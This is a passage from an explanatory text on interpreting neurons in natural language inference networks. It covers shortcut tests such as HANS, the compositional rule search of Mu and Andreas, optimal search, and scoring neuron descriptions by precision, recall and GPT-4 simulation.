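| (red, red) | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| (green, green) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| **Double difference** | **0.93** | **0.00** | **0.46** |

The double difference is calculated as before, except that a word is replaced with the other colour instead of being deleted. It adds the neuron's activations for the two clashing combinations and subtracts those for the two matching ones. For the clash detector, this gives 0.60 + 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.93. For the detector of "red" in the premise, it gives 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.58 − 0.12 = 0.00. A neuron that responds to identical colours would have a large negative value.

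Two of the four combinations are clashes, so a clash detector's double difference is about twice the gap between a clash and a match. With deletion, only one combination contains a clash, so the two versions produce numbers on different scales, and a researcher shouldn't compare them directly.

Redundant words can mislead here, as they do with deletion. The neuron in the last column responds to "red" wherever it occurs, and with max pooling two occurrences have no more effect than one. Its double difference is therefore 0.46, even though it doesn't compare the sentences. The problem is visible in the individual activations, where (red, red) is as high as (red, green).

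More colours make the pattern clearer, and six colours give 36 combinations. A clash detector should be active for the 30 in which the colours differ and inactive for the 6 in which they match, while a detector of "red" in either sentence should be active for only the 11 that contain "red". Repeating the test with jackets, hats and cars would show whether the result depends on the word "shirt".

### Minimal pairs and the ignored "black"

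All the sentences in the two-by-two design repeat the word "shirt", so the results can't show whether the repeated noun matters. Minimal pairs can test this because each differs from another in a single property.

This matters for the colour heat map of Liu and colleagues, which pairs "A person in a red shirt and black pants hunched over" with "A person is wearing a green shirt". The low activation at "black" could reflect contextual understanding, but the neuron may also respond strongly only when the same noun appears in both sentences. "Shirt" occurs in both, right after "red" and "green", whereas "pants", the noun after "black", doesn't appear in the hypothesis.

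The table for neuron 17 fits this reading well, though neuron 17 may not be the neuron in the heat map. Each of its three pairs repeats a word ("jacket", "uniform" or "wearing"). Repetition also explains (blue jacket, blue jacket), which a clash of colours does not. But repetition alone can't explain the heat map, because "person" also occurs in both sentences and the activation there is much lower. The neuron would have to respond to repeated clothing words in particular.

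Five hypotheses, all with the original premise, would distinguish between the main possibilities:

| Hypothesis | Repeated clothing word | Any two different colours | Different colours on the same garment | Any contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person is wearing a green shirt | High | High | High | High |
| A person is wearing a red shirt | High | High | Low | Low |
| A person is wearing a cotton shirt | High | Low | Low | Low |
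| A person is wearing a green hat | Low | High | Low | Low |
| A person is standing up straight | Low | Low | Low | High |

Each column has a different pattern. The hypothesis with the red shirt still counts as two different colours because the premise also contains "black". The last hypothesis contradicts "hunched over" without mentioning clothes, so it tests whether the neuron responds to contradictions in general. A neuron that responds only to "red" in the premise would activate strongly for all five.

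It also helps to swap the colours in the premise, so that the shirt is black and the pants are red. A neuron for different colours on the same garment should then be most active around (black, green), while one that just prefers "red" should be most active around the pants.

Researchers also use small edits to test whole networks. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) cites earlier work on contrast sets, in which researchers changed test examples just enough to change the correct label, and accuracy fell by 10 to 25 per cent. A researcher can test a neuron with the same sentences by recording its activation instead of the predicted label.

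### When the relation is only word overlap

A neuron may depend on both sentences and still respond to a relation too shallow for the task. The clearest example is a hypothesis that repeats words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of other hypotheses. A hypothesis-only test will not detect this pattern because its classifier never receives the premise.

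McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS around three such shortcuts. They wrote templates and filled them with words to make 30,000 sentence pairs. In half of these pairs the shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. They then tested BERT, a transformer that they had trained on MNLI:

| Shortcut: the premise entails… | Example where it fails | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
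|---|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, where guessing would give 50 per cent, it failed every example in which the subject and object trade places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Three older networks did about as badly overall. Mechanical Turk workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they were about equally accurate whether the shortcut gave the right answer (75 per cent) or the wrong one (77 per cent), so they were evidently not using it.

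The training data seems largely responsible. MNLI contains 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples similar to HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100 per cent in every category. Results were less consistent when they left some sentence types out of the added data. When they left out passive sentences, for example, BERT still got none of them right.

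A neuron that detects repeated words can therefore pass the earlier tests. Shuffling the partner would reduce its activation, swapping the sentences would not, and its double difference would be large and negative. These results correctly suggest that the neuron compares the two sentences, but it would be wrong to call it an entailment neuron. Sentence pairs like the one about the judge and the lawyer are a good check, because the words stay the same while the meaning changes.

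### Which word belongs to which

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, ran two similar tests with sentences from SNLI itself. They made 971 sentence pairs for the first by swapping the subject and object of a premise, and 1,783 for the second by adding the same adjective to different nouns. An invented example of the second is "A man in a red hat holds a bag" and "A man in a hat holds a red bag".

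They tested seven networks that scored between 85 and 88 per cent on ordinary SNLI pairs. When the subject and object were swapped, the networks predicted entailment for 85 to nearly 100 per cent of the pairs, whereas people chose contradiction for 84 per cent of a sample. When an adjective was moved, people chose neutral 88 per cent of the time, but six of the networks predicted entailment at least 82 per cent of the time. The seventh, DIIN, chose neutral for 45 per cent of the pairs. It applies a convolutional network to a table of word pairs, which may help it link an adjective to its noun, but it labelled fewer than 5 per cent of the pairs with a swapped subject and object as contradictions.

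If a network can't distinguish a red hat from a red bag in the adjective test, its colour neuron probably doesn't track which object has which colour. Nie and colleagues did not test the coupled LSTMs, so their results make the contextual reading of "black" less likely but don't rule it out.

They also showed that SNLI accuracy depends little on word order. When they shuffled the words of every training sentence, ESIM's accuracy on the development set fell only from 88.2 to 86.8 per cent. To find harder examples, they trained a simple classifier on the important words in each sentence and on pairs of such words across the two sentences, much like the pairs in a neuron's list. They kept the 999 development examples in which this classifier gave a wrong label at least 70 per cent probability. On these, ESIM scored 55.3 per cent when trained normally and 45.5 per cent when trained on shuffled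 words. Always choosing the most common label would score 43.3 per cent, and humans scored about 81 per cent. These examples are useful for finding neurons that respond to more than word pairs.

Success on one test does not reliably predict success on another. After training on exchanged subjects and objects, ESIM got 99.1 per cent of that test right but only 6.5 per cent of the test with moved adjectives. After training on moved adjectives, it got 99.6 per cent of the adjective test right but only 1.0 per cent of the subject and object test. A neuron that distinguishes a red shirt from red trousers may likewise fail to distinguish who is wearing them.

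### Clues in newer models and data

The networks in these studies are old, but SNLI still contains the same clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that receives only hypotheses. The paper's main model gives less weight during training to examples full of such clues. Without this adjustment, SNLI accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points. This difference doesn't measure how much the model relies on the clues, because the test set contains them too.

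Replacing human writers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone. The classifier correctly labelled 72 per cent of SNLI examples and 88 per cent of examples written by GPT-4, by now an old model. GPT-4's examples apparently contain some of the same patterns as the workers' examples, and more regularly. These two studies examine datasets and classifiers trained on them, so they don't show how far current large language models use the same clues to answer NLI questions.

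Collecting data differently can weaken the clues. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses intended to fool a model. RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, scored 83.5 per cent on SNLI after training only on this data, but 47.0 per cent when it was trained and tested on the hypotheses alone. Neurons that respond to one word in the hypothesis are less useful to a network trained on such data, so it may be a better place to look for neurons that compare the two sentences.

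## Describing neurons by searching over logical rules

In the studies so far, a person read a neuron's top pairs and proposed a description. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced this reading with a search. Their program starts from simple properties, such as "the premise contains 'man'", and combines them with AND, OR and NOT. It searches for the combination that best matches the set of sentence pairs that activate the neuron. A computer can check such a rule on any sentence pair, which it can't do with a description such as "words related to color".

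The method extends NetDissect, which labels each unit in an image network with the single concept that best matches it. Mu and Andreas applied their method to an image network and an NLI network.

### The network and the features

The NLI network has a separate encoder for each sentence, a recurrent network that reads in both directions and produces a vector of 512 numbers. The next layer receives the two vectors, their elementwise product and their difference, for a total of 2,048 numbers. Two layers of 1,024 neurons follow, and a final step produces the probabilities of the three labels.

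Mu and Andreas examined the second of these layers, mainly because the encoders' neurons are far from the prediction. Each neuron in this layer has one activation per sentence pair and can respond to relations between the sentences. The layer uses ReLU, so activations are never negative, and they counted a neuron as active when its activation was above zero.

They ran the network on the 10,000 SNLI development pairs and kept the neurons that were active for at least 500 of them. Many others were "dead". The program then recorded which of these features each sentence pair had:

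- Each of the 2,000 most common words, with separate features for the premise and the hypothesis. That makes 4,000 features, written pre:man, hyp:man and so on.
- Each part of speech, again with separate features for the two sentences.
- Word overlap above 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Overlap is the number of different words that occur in both sentences, divided by the number that occur in either.

The overlap features can reveal neurons that support the word-overlap shortcut described by McCoy and colleagues. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the rules may use a NEIGHBORS operator, which is true if a sentence contains any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word, measured by distance between word vectors.

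### Measuring how well a rule fits

The search scores each rule by intersection over union (IoU):

$\mathrm{IoU} = \dfrac{\text{sentence pairs for which the rule is true and the neuron is active}}{\text{sentence pairs for which the rule is true or the neuron is active, or both}}$

The score is 1 if the rule is true for exactly the pairs that activate the neuron, and 0 if it is true for none of them.

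Here is an invented example with ten sentence pairs, in which the neuron is active for pairs 1 to 4:

| Rule | True for pairs | Both | Either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hyp:sleeping | 1, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| hyp:sleeping OR hyp:sitting | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| (hyp:sleeping OR hyp:sitting) AND NOT pre:sitting | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| The hypothesis contains a noun | 1 to 10 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |

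The first rule is never wrong when it applies, but it misses half of the active pairs. The last rule covers all of the active pairs, along with six that leave the neuron inactive. IoU penalises both faults. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) makes the same point with a hypothetical neuron that is active only for dogs and cats. Only "pet" would have a perfect IoU. "Dog" and "animal" are both wrong descriptions, yet "dog" would have perfect precision (how often the neuron is active when the description applies) and "animal" would have perfect recall (how much of the neuron's activity the description covers).

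### Building a rule step by step

Trying every rule is impossible. With the 4,000 word features alone and three ways to attach each new one (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ rules with five features, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search:

1. Score every single feature and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Attach every feature to each of the ten in every allowed way, and score the results.
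3. Keep the ten best rules and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

Each round tests about 120,000 rules, but the search can miss a good combination if its parts score poorly alone. For example, a neuron might be active mainly when the premise contains "red" and the hypothesis contains "green". If the neuron is inactive for most sentences with "red" or with "green", neither feature scores well alone, and the search may drop both before trying them together.

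Longer rules fit the neurons better, and in the NLI network the scores were still rising beyond 30 features. Longer rules are also more often unique to one neuron. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one feature, 39 per cent of the rules belonged to a single neuron, and 17 neurons shared the rule that the premise contains a singular noun. With five features, 96 per cent were unique. They take this as a sign that the neurons are specialised. But with so many possible rules, two neurons that do nearly the same thing could easily get different ones because of small differences on a few sentence pairs.

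### Rules for five neurons

The paper shows these rules, here translated into words, with a limit of five features. The last three columns contain the weights that connect the neuron to the score for each label:

| Unit | Rule | IoU | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | Either "man" is in the premise but not the hypothesis, or "eating" is in the hypothesis, and in both cases "woman" is not in the premise; or "dancing" is in the hypothesis | 0.123 | −0.046 | −0.021 | 0.040 |
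| 15 | "Eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" is in the hypothesis, and "sits" is not in the premise | 0.239 | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
| 99 | Overlap is above 75%, with no adjective in the hypothesis and no "people" in the premise; or "basket" or "tv" is in the premise | 0.118 | 0.043 | −0.029 | −0.021 |
| 39 | "Nobody" is in the hypothesis, and the premise has no "hair", no adverb and no "'s" | 0.465 | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
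| 473 | The premise contains a noun, and the hypothesis has no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" | 0.586 | 0.020 | 0.016 | −0.050 |

The weights from this last hidden layer are easy to interpret because the network multiplies each activation by its weight for a label and adds the result to that label's score. Most activations the paper prints for top examples are between 20 and 45. At an activation of 20, unit 39 would add 0.94 to the contradiction score and subtract 2.34 from the entailment score. If nothing else changed, that would multiply the odds of contradiction relative to entailment by about 27. The other neurons in the layer contribute to the same scores, so one neuron rarely determines the answer by itself.

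The rules for units 15 and 39 contain some of the words that often signal contradiction in SNLI, and both neurons favour that label. Rules for neurons that favour the other labels likewise contain words typical of those labels. Unit 302, which favours neutral, has a rule with "for", "to", "home", "after" and "their" in the hypothesis. One of its top examples pairs a toddler walking along a path with a toddler "walking to his mom", a plausible detail that the premise doesn't mention.

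A neuron's short name can make its rule look tidier than it is. Mu and Andreas label unit 15 "sitting only in hypothesis", but the rule excludes only the word "sits" from the premise, so it is also true when both sentences contain "sitting". They label unit 870 "gender-sensitive", but its IoU is only 0.123. At that IoU, a neuron active for 1,000 pairs and a rule true for 1,000 would overlap on only about 220.

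Some of the strongest examples don't satisfy the rules. One of the two for unit 870 has the premise "A guy pointing at a giant blackberry" and the hypothesis "A woman tearing down a giant display". The premise contains "guy" instead of "man", and the hypothesis contains neither "eating" nor "dancing", so the rule is false. In the other example, which does satisfy the rule, a man in the premise becomes "women" in the hypothesis. A person who read both examples would probably say the neuron responds to a change from male to female, which describes both of them.

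Unit 99 has a similar problem. In one of its examples, the premise is "A woman in a light blue jacket is riding a bike" and the hypothesis is "A women in a jacket riding a bike". Counting the full stop as a word, the sentences share 6 of 11 distinct words, or 55 per cent, which is below the rule's 75 per cent threshold.

Rules and top pairs can disagree like this because a rule has to fit every sentence pair with an activation above zero, regardless of its size, while the top pairs reflect only the highest activations. A later paper by La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), finds separate rules for different ranges of activation.

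Mu and Andreas chose which neurons to show more systematically than Liu and colleagues did. Besides the selected examples, their appendix shows the first 25 reliably active neurons in numerical order, skipping those already shown. However, Unit 39 doesn't seem to meet their requirement of 500 active pairs. Gururangan and colleagues' word counts suggest that "nobody" occurs in at most about 105 contradictions in the development set. If the rule is true for at most 105 pairs and its IoU is 0.465, the neuron can be active for at most about 226. With so few examples, the conditions about "hair", adverbs and "'s" may just remove a few pairs for which the neuron happened to be inactive.

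### A high score for an unclear neuron

Unit 473 has the highest IoU of the five, yet Mu and Andreas call it "unclear" and say that their features don't explain it well. This is because its rule is true for almost every sentence pair. Nearly every photo caption contains a noun, and few hypotheses contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". When a rule is always true, its IoU is the proportion of sentence pairs that activate the neuron, so Unit 473 is probably active for somewhat more than half of the pairs.

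Two invented neurons illustrate the problem, again with 10,000 sentence pairs:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs for which the neuron is active | 6,000 | 600 |
| Pairs for which the rule is true | 9,500 | 300 |
| Both | 5,700 | 200 |
| IoU | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Neuron active when the rule is true | 60% | 67% |
| Neuron active overall | 60% | 6% |

The rule for neuron A gives no information about when the neuron is active, because the neuron is active just as often when the rule is true as when it is false. Neuron B is about eleven times as likely to be active when its rule is true, but that rule's IoU is only half as high as neuron A's. Researchers should therefore report how often each neuron is active and compare its rule's IoU with that of a rule that is always true.

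The rule for unit 473 may be partly informative. The three words it excludes are typical of contradictions, and the neuron's weights count against contradiction. The neuron might be active by default and switch off when the hypothesis looks like a contradiction. The IoU alone can't test this, but measuring how often the neuron is active with and without each of the three words would.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the activation cutoff and the features used. In the image network, Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active only for the top 0.5 per cent of its activations, and the average IoU was 0.099 with ten features. Most of the NLI scores are higher, but that doesn't mean the NLI neurons are easier to understand, since the cutoff and the features both differ.

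### Better-described neurons and lower accuracy

Mu and Andreas also asked whether neurons with good descriptions are useful to the network. For each neuron, they measured the whole network's accuracy on the sentence pairs that activated it. In the NLI network, this accuracy was lower for neurons with a higher IoU, with a correlation of −0.60 for rules of up to three features. In the image network, the same calculation with ten features gave a positive correlation of 0.31.

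Mu and Andreas's explanation is that the concepts people have marked in images, such as objects and their parts, are relevant to recognising a scene, whereas rules about single words are too simple for NLI, which requires comparing the meanings of two sentences. If such a rule describes a neuron accurately, the neuron is probably relying on a coincidence in the data, and the network makes more mistakes when it does. They conclude more generally that a neuron's "interpretability" can be associated with good or bad performance, depending on the concepts in the search.

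This explanation is plausible, but telltale words usually point to the right label in SNLI. A network should therefore do well on ordinary SNLI pairs that activate a "nobody" neuron, and make mistakes mainly when the telltale word points to the wrong label.

IoU may partly explain this, because neurons that are active for most sentence pairs can get high scores from nearly empty rules. The best-described neurons in this calculation may therefore include many like unit 473. The correlation could then partly reflect how often neurons are active and which sentence pairs activate them. Repeating the calculation among neurons that are active about equally often would help separate these effects, but the paper doesn't report this.

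### Editing sentences to mislead the network

If a rule captures something that the network relies on, it should be possible to use the rule to cause a mistake. Mu and Andreas chose neurons that respond to suspicious words and edited sentences by hand so that the correct label changed but the network got it wrong. They show four examples:

| Unit and its main words | Edit | Other sentence | Correct label | Prediction |
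|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39: "nobody" | Hypothesis: "The ladies are cooking" → "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | Premise: "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" | Entailment → neutral | Entailment → contradiction |
| 133: words close to "couch", "inside", "home" | Hypothesis: "5 women sit around a table" → the same with "near a couch" added | Premise: "5 women sit around a table doing some crafts" | Entailment → neutral | Entailment → contradiction |
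| 15: "sitting" | Premise about a woman holding golf balls: "while reaching down into a golf hole" removed | Hypothesis: "A blond woman is sitting down" | Contradiction → neutral | Remains contradiction |
| 941: "inside", "not", "indoors" | Premise: "Two people are sitting in a station" → "in a pool" | Hypothesis: "A couple of people are inside and not standing" | Entailment → neutral | Remains entailment |

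In the first example, the original hypothesis follows from the premise because the women are preparing a meal. In the edited hypothesis, nobody else is cooking. The premise neither confirms nor rules this out, so the correct label becomes neutral. The network instead predicts a contradiction, as we would expect from the weights of unit 39.

In the last two examples, the edit removes the evidence for the original label and leaves the hypothesis unchanged. The woman with the golf balls may well be sitting down once the premise no longer describes her reaching into a hole. The network still predicts the original label, which is consistent with a neuron that responds to the hypothesis regardless of the premise.

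These edits are good evidence that the network makes predictable mistakes with certain words, but weaker evidence about the neurons. The paper doesn't report how many edits failed or the neurons' activations before and after each edit. Adding "nobody" probably changes the activations of many neurons at once, so the network might still predict a contradiction if unit 39 were removed.

Mu and Andreas themselves warn against treating the rules as causal proof that a model encodes a concept, and add that neuron-level explanations can't establish a chain of causes from input to decision. They also warn against concluding that a network doesn't encode a concept because the search finds no rule for it, since the network may still encode the concept, perhaps across several neurons.

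### Relations that the features can't express

The search can only use the features it is given, and apart from the four levels of overlap, each feature describes only one sentence. None records word order. The 2021 survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* presents the method as a simpler kind of rule generation because it mainly relates the presence of words to a neuron's activation. This simplicity is a serious limitation for sentence-pair networks, where the most interesting neurons would be those that compare the sentences.

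"The sentences mention different colours" is a single idea, but the features can only express it as a list of combinations:

(pre:red AND hyp:green) OR (pre:green AND hyp:red) OR (pre:red AND hyp:blue) OR …

Six colours require 30 such combinations. The search can't build even the first two, because it adds one feature at a time to the whole rule. From "pre:red AND hyp:green" it can go to "(pre:red AND hyp:green) OR pre:green". But if it then adds "AND hyp:red", that condition also applies to the first combination, which would then require both "green" and "red" in the hypothesis. NEIGHBORS can shorten a list of colours within one sentence, but it doesn't test whether the colours in the two sentences differ.

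This may matter for several neurons in the appendix. In the strongest example for unit 386, the premise describes a man's clothes at length, and the hypothesis repeats the description word for word except that his white socks become blue. In another, a woman walks past a store in the premise and a pharmacy in the hypothesis. The unit's rule, which has an IoU of 0.198, combines overlap above 75 per cent and a preposition in the hypothesis, with "not", "no" and "only" as alternatives. It includes the high overlap but not the changed word.

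The weights suggest that the changed word is important. Unit 99, whose rule also requires high overlap, favours entailment with a weight of 0.043. Unit 386 has weights of −0.075 for entailment and 0.060 for contradiction, so it works against the overlap shortcut. It may respond to a replaced detail or to any small difference between the sentences, but the available features don't distinguish between these possibilities.

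Unit 134 is similar. In its three strongest examples, a red hat becomes a blue one, winter becomes summer, and a police officer's motorcycle becomes a unicorn. The rule reflects this only by requiring that "blue" not be in the premise. A reader might describe the pattern as "a detail replaced by an incompatible one", although three examples are too few to be sure.

The remedy is to add features that describe relations, such as "the sentences contain different colours", "a hypothesis word is a more general term for a premise word" or "the same noun has different adjectives". The search accepts any property that is either true or false for a sentence pair. Adding every pair of the 2,000 words would create 4 million features, so it is more practical to use categories, or only the word pairs that occur in a neuron's top examples. Reading the top pairs is still useful because it suggests which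 relations to include and, as Mu and Andreas point out, a feature missing from the data can't appear in an explanation.

### Guaranteed optimal rules

Even with the right features, beam search may not find the best rule. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) developed a search that always finds the best rule up to a chosen length, and used it to check how often beam search misses it.

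The method relies on another way of writing the score:

$\mathrm{IoU} = \dfrac{I}{N + E}$

$I$ is the number of inputs for which the rule is true and the neuron is active, $N$ is the number for which the neuron is active, and $E$ is the number for which the rule is true but the neuron is inactive. For any unfinished rule, the program calculates an upper limit on the score it could reach with more features. If this limit is below a score that another rule is certain to reach, the program discards the unfinished rule and all rules that would extend it.

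For example, suppose a neuron is active for 500 inputs and an unfinished rule covers 100 of them. If the two most helpful remaining features can add at most 60 and 40, $I$ can't exceed 200. Even if later features removed every wrong match, the IoU would be at most 200 / 500 = 0.40. Once the program has found a rule with an IoU of 0.45, it can ignore this one. Because the limits are never too low, the program can't discard the best rule.

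La Rosa and Gilpin tested 50 randomly chosen neurons in each of three image networks. They allowed three features per rule and compared the results with a beam search that kept five rules per round, half as many as Mu and Andreas kept. In a dataset where concepts often overlap, beam search missed the best result for 9 per cent of the neurons in ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet.

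Most of the missed rules used different concepts from those beam search found, and they often involved AND or AND NOT. In other cases, the concepts were the same but the structure was different. For example, beam search described one neuron as "(table OR sink) AND white", but the best rule was "(white AND table) OR sink". Beam search can't change an earlier step, so once it had combined "table" and "sink", it couldn't apply "white" to the tables alone.

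Some beam-search rules had the same score as the optimal rule but a misleading structure. One was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset contains no such images, so the data don't support this. The optimal rule applies the exclusion only to flowers.

Where the two methods disagreed, the new search raised the average IoU slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. It took about as long as ordinary beam search, roughly an hour and a half per neuron for ResNet on the same dataset.

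La Rosa and Gilpin did not test their method on language. It should work there in principle, because it needs only a table of which features are true for which inputs. But its limits are most precise for inputs that have exactly one feature, and every SNLI pair has many words and parts of speech. With few or no single-feature inputs, the limits are looser and the program has to examine more rules. La Rosa and Gilpin say their search could be slower on the NLI network of Mu and Andreas.

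An optimal search would still be worth trying, because beam search tended to miss rules with AND or AND NOT in images, and a rule that compares two sentences usually needs one of these, as in "'man' in the premise and not in the hypothesis". But better features should probably come first. Even an optimal search could not describe a clash of colours with a few of the existing features, whereas one new feature for different colours would make it a rule of length one.

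## Scoring a description on new sentence pairs

A description can fit the examples it was based on and still fail on others, so a researcher tests it by applying it to new sentence pairs and comparing its predictions with the neuron's activations. The test is the same whether a person, a search program or a language model produced the description. Mu and Andreas scored their rules on the same sentence pairs their search had used to find them, and Liu and colleagues did not score their descriptions.

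### Precision and recall

A description can be wrong in two ways. Some sentence pairs may fit it without activating the neuron, and others may activate the neuron without fitting it. Precision and recall measure these errors separately:

$\text{precision} = \dfrac{\text{pairs that fit and activate the neuron}}{\text{pairs that fit}}$

$\text{recall} = \dfrac{\text{pairs that fit and activate the neuron}}{\text{pairs that activate the neuron}}$

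Here are invented results for the description "the sentences mention two different colours":

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the description | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Does not fit | 280 | 9,520 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Precision is 120 / 200 = 60 per cent, and recall is 120 / 400 = 30 per cent. The description is informative, because the neuron is active for 60 per cent of the pairs that fit it and only 4 per cent of all pairs. But it misses 70 per cent of the pairs that activate the neuron. The IoU is 120 / 480 = 0.25, but we can't tell from the IoU alone whether precision or recall is lower.

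Some studies swap the two names. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that the names switch if the researcher treats the neuron as a detector of the concept rather than the description as a prediction of the neuron. Stating the fraction in words is therefore safest.

Precision and recall also depend on when the neuron counts as active. An LSTM neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so the researcher must choose a cutoff, such as half the neuron's highest activation, before looking at the new pairs. Lowering the cutoff can only raise precision or leave it unchanged, but recall may rise or fall. Reporting results at two or three cutoffs shows how much the choice affects them.

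### Why the top pairs hide both errors

The results in the table are possible even if all of the neuron's top 20 pairs mention two different colours. The 80 pairs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive have activations too low to appear in the top 20. The 280 pairs that activate the neuron but don't fit the description will also be absent if they activate it only moderately.

Human evaluations nevertheless typically show people only the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the description fits them, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025). In their own study, they tested five description methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image networks. Two workers marked whether the described concept was present in each of 90 inputs per neuron, and evaluating all 1,000 descriptions cost $720. Methods that used only the highest activations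 produced descriptions that were too specific to account for the weaker activations.

### A blind test

The following procedure measures both errors:

1. Write the description and choose the cutoff using one set of sentence pairs, such as the SNLI development set.
2. From another set, such as the test set, draw pairs that fit the description, pairs that activate the neuron, and pairs that do neither.
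3. Add near misses, which resemble fitting pairs but don't fit.
4. Give raters the description and the sentence pairs in random order, without the activations, and ask them to predict for each pair whether the neuron is active.
5. Repeat the test with random neurons and shuffled descriptions.
6. Report the results for every neuron examined, including those that nobody could describe.

The raters don't see the neuron's activations because many cases are debatable, and a rater who knows that the neuron was active may interpret the description generously. A language model can replace the raters if it isn't given the activations either.

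Drawing the pairs completely at random would be inefficient because, in the invented example, 200 pairs would include only about 4 that fit the description and 8 that activate the neuron. Estimating precision from 100 fitting pairs and recall from 100 active ones is better, and gives each percentage a margin of error of up to about 10 points. A program can find candidate fitting pairs by searching both sentences for colour words, but the raters should confirm them.

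For the description "two different colours", near misses include the same colour twice ("a red shirt", "a red shirt"), a colour and a pattern ("a red shirt", "a striped shirt"), and two colours in the premise with none in the hypothesis. Results on these pairs belong in a separate table, because recall should describe the pairs that occur in the corpus, and adding many invented pairs would change it.

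Random neurons show whether the description is specific to this neuron. If 20 other neurons are also active for about 60 per cent of the fitting pairs, the description does little to distinguish this neuron from them. Shuffled descriptions, which belong to other neurons in the same layer, show what score a neuron gets by chance. That score can be high if the neuron is active for most pairs, as when unit 473 had a high IoU with a nearly empty rule.

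### Descriptions written by a language model

Networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons have too many for people to read. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the testing for GPT-2 XL, a small language model, with the much larger GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe three steps:

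1. Explain: GPT-4 receives texts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description. The examples come from the 20 strongest of 50,000 texts.
2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives only the description and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Score: a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions are no help.

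The simulation step is a blind prediction, as in the procedure above. Bills and colleagues had difficulty with random texts because most neurons are rarely active, so they also reported a "top-and-random" score, calculated on a mix of strongly activating and random texts.

They considered a more demanding score as well. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the language model's output changes:

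$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \dfrac{\text{change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{change in output with the average activation}}$

This score is 1 if the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 if they work no better than a constant. It took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

OpenAI researchers described all 307,200 neurons in the model. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the "vast majority" scored poorly. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. Scores were lower still in larger models. A paper that showed only the successes could give hundreds of convincing examples, and readers wouldn't know that they came from less than 1 per cent of the neurons.

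Descriptions scored higher when GPT-4 was asked to think of possible counterexamples and then revise the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. People can do the same, but they need new sentence pairs for the final score because the revised description has been fitted to the counterexamples.

### Errors in the best-scoring descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence containing each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the description. They checked the data by hand and found over 95 per cent of the sentences valid.

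Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two and is high only if both are high, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions contained information about their own neurons. But about a third of the predicted activations did not occur, and the descriptions missed half of the actual activations.

These results are consistent with the high correlations, because each correlation came from only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only for "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake is visible only if one of the random texts contains "2001". In the invented colour example, 80 of 10,000 pairs fit the description without activating the neuron. The chance that five random pairs include at least one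 of them is $1 - (1 - 0.008)^5$, or about 4 per cent.

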